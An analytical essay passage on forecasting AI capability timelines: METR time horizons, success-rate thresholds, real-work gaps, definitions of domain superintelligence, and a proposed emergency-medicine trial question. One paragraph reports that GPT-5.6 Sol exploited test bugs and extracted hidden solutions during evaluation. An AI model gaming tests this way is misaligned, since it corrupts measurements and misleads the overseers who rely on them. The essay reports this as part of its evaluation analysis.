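The last two rows are extrapolations, and the gap may be much wider for some kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the 50% horizon were one working year (2,000 hours) and the 90% horizon were two eight-hour days, the gap would be seven doublings, or 28 months.

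An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable the failures are. METR ran a GPT-5 agent several times on tasks near its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who could recognise the first group in advance would have a very reliable system for those tasks without waiting for a better model.

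The forecast date can also depend on what counts as success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. The difference equals about 18 months of progress, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

### What the comparator and real conditions do to the date

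METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know no more about each project than a new employee would. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could need as little as a tenth of the time. If we measure tasks by that expert's time instead, an AI system needs up to 3.3 more doublings, or 13 months, to reach the same horizon. Comparing the system with a whole team would probably make the date later still, but we can't tell how much later from METR's figures.

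The tasks are also easier than most real work because they come with clear instructions and software can score the results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that none involves working with other agents and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers. That seems too strong for programming, where longer horizons have come with more successful work inside AI companies, but the tasks are still very different from real work.

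Naam measured that gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At 80% success, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. At four months per doubling, those gaps correspond to delays of 20 and 21 months. These delays probably include some of the comparator effect, because a company's researchers know their own projects, so adding the two delays together would count that part twice.

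The wait could be much longer if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives very rough horizons for real work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
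|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely grew. Each curve is based on only two points and extrapolated to shorter tasks, so the exact values could easily be wrong. But they show how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam, who looks at 80% success, finds slow progress in the company's data.

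Work that requires judgement may take longer still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

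Of the three choices, moving from tests to real conditions probably changes the date most. It adds nearly two years even if the four-month trend holds, and more if it doesn't. Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, or comparing AI with an expert in the field instead of a newcomer, adds about a year. Requiring 99% success could change the date as much as real conditions do, since the extrapolation for that level gives 31 months.

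The breadth of work a definition covers can affect the forecast date even more. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, which take 40 months at four months per doubling. Breadth is probably also the main reason the expert panel put 20 years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI.

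### Four domains, three definitions

The same choices determine which domains already have a domain-specific superintelligence:

| Domain | Beats a typical practitioner on a test | Beats the best experts on a test | Outperforms the field in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games such as chess and Go | Met | Met | Met |
| Mathematics | Met | Met, for solving set problems | Untested |
| Code | Met | Met, for contest problems | Not met |
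| Medicine | Met, for diagnosing difficult written cases | Untested | Untested |

AI meets all three definitions in games because a chess match is both the test and the practice. Stockfish has trouble with fortresses, but it still qualifies because only wins count under these definitions.

In mathematics, "met" refers to the breadth of GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath, because the best experts did not take the test under the same conditions. The entry in the third column is "untested" because that column also covers choosing questions and building theories.

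For code, the best evidence of superhuman test performance comes from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best student team solved 11. But in October 2026, agents still failed at more than half of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

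Medicine's last two columns are untested because specialists did not take MAI-DxO's test and professionals could overrule the AI in the clinical studies.

Two people who agree about every result in the table can still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. Someone who uses the first column can say it already has in all four domains, while someone who uses the last can say it exists only in games.

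### A forecasting question for medicine

A useful question has to fix these choices in advance. This one covers diagnosis in emergency departments:

One question to forecast is whether, by 31 December 2030, a peer-reviewed journal will publish a randomised trial in which an AI system made at most half as many serious diagnostic errors as the hospitals' usual teams, who have access to specialists and reference works but not to AI advice. The trial must include at least 10,000 adults with a new complaint, some of whom turn out to be healthy, at ten or more hospitals in at least three countries. The AI system questions the patients, chooses the tests and makes the diagnosis, though doctors may overrule it for safety for no more than 5% of patients. After 90 days, independent doctors who don't know which group a patient was in count the serious errors, defined as wrong or missed diagnoses, including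 false alarms, that led to death, lasting injury or an unnecessary invasive procedure. The AI system must also make no more serious errors than the teams among the fifth of patients with the rarest diagnoses.

The AI is compared with a team because hospital staff can already consult colleagues and specialists. The teams can't use AI, since the trial would otherwise compare one AI system with another. A hospital deciding what to buy might prefer to compare AI alone with a team that uses AI, and AI alone would probably take longer to outperform such a team.

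The sample has to be large because serious errors are uncommon. If the teams made one with 6% of patients, they would make about 300 in a group of 5,000, and the AI system could make no more than 150 in a group of the same size. The rarest fifth of cases would include about 1,000 patients in each group, enough to reveal a system that does well on average but badly on unusual cases. The sample also has to include patients who turn out to be healthy, so that false alarms can be measured, which MAI-DxO's tests could not do. Using several countries reduces the chance that the result depends on one hospital's patients or records.

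The conditions require the AI system to deal with people who forget or omit things. Limiting how often doctors may overrule it keeps the result from depending mostly on their skill. The 90-day wait gives the disease time to become clear. Halving the errors is a far bigger reduction than the Nairobi study found, but the usual definition of superintelligence requires a large margin.

The date falls two years after the end of 2028, when the more precise version of Suleyman's forecast expires, because researchers need that time to recruit patients, follow them and publish the results.

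If nobody publishes such a trial in time, the answer is no, even if a good enough system exists. Forecasters should therefore give two probabilities. For example, they might give a 30% chance that a suitable trial appears by the deadline and a 60% chance that the AI system meets the standard if one does appear. The overall forecast is then 18%, mostly because a suitable trial may not appear in time.
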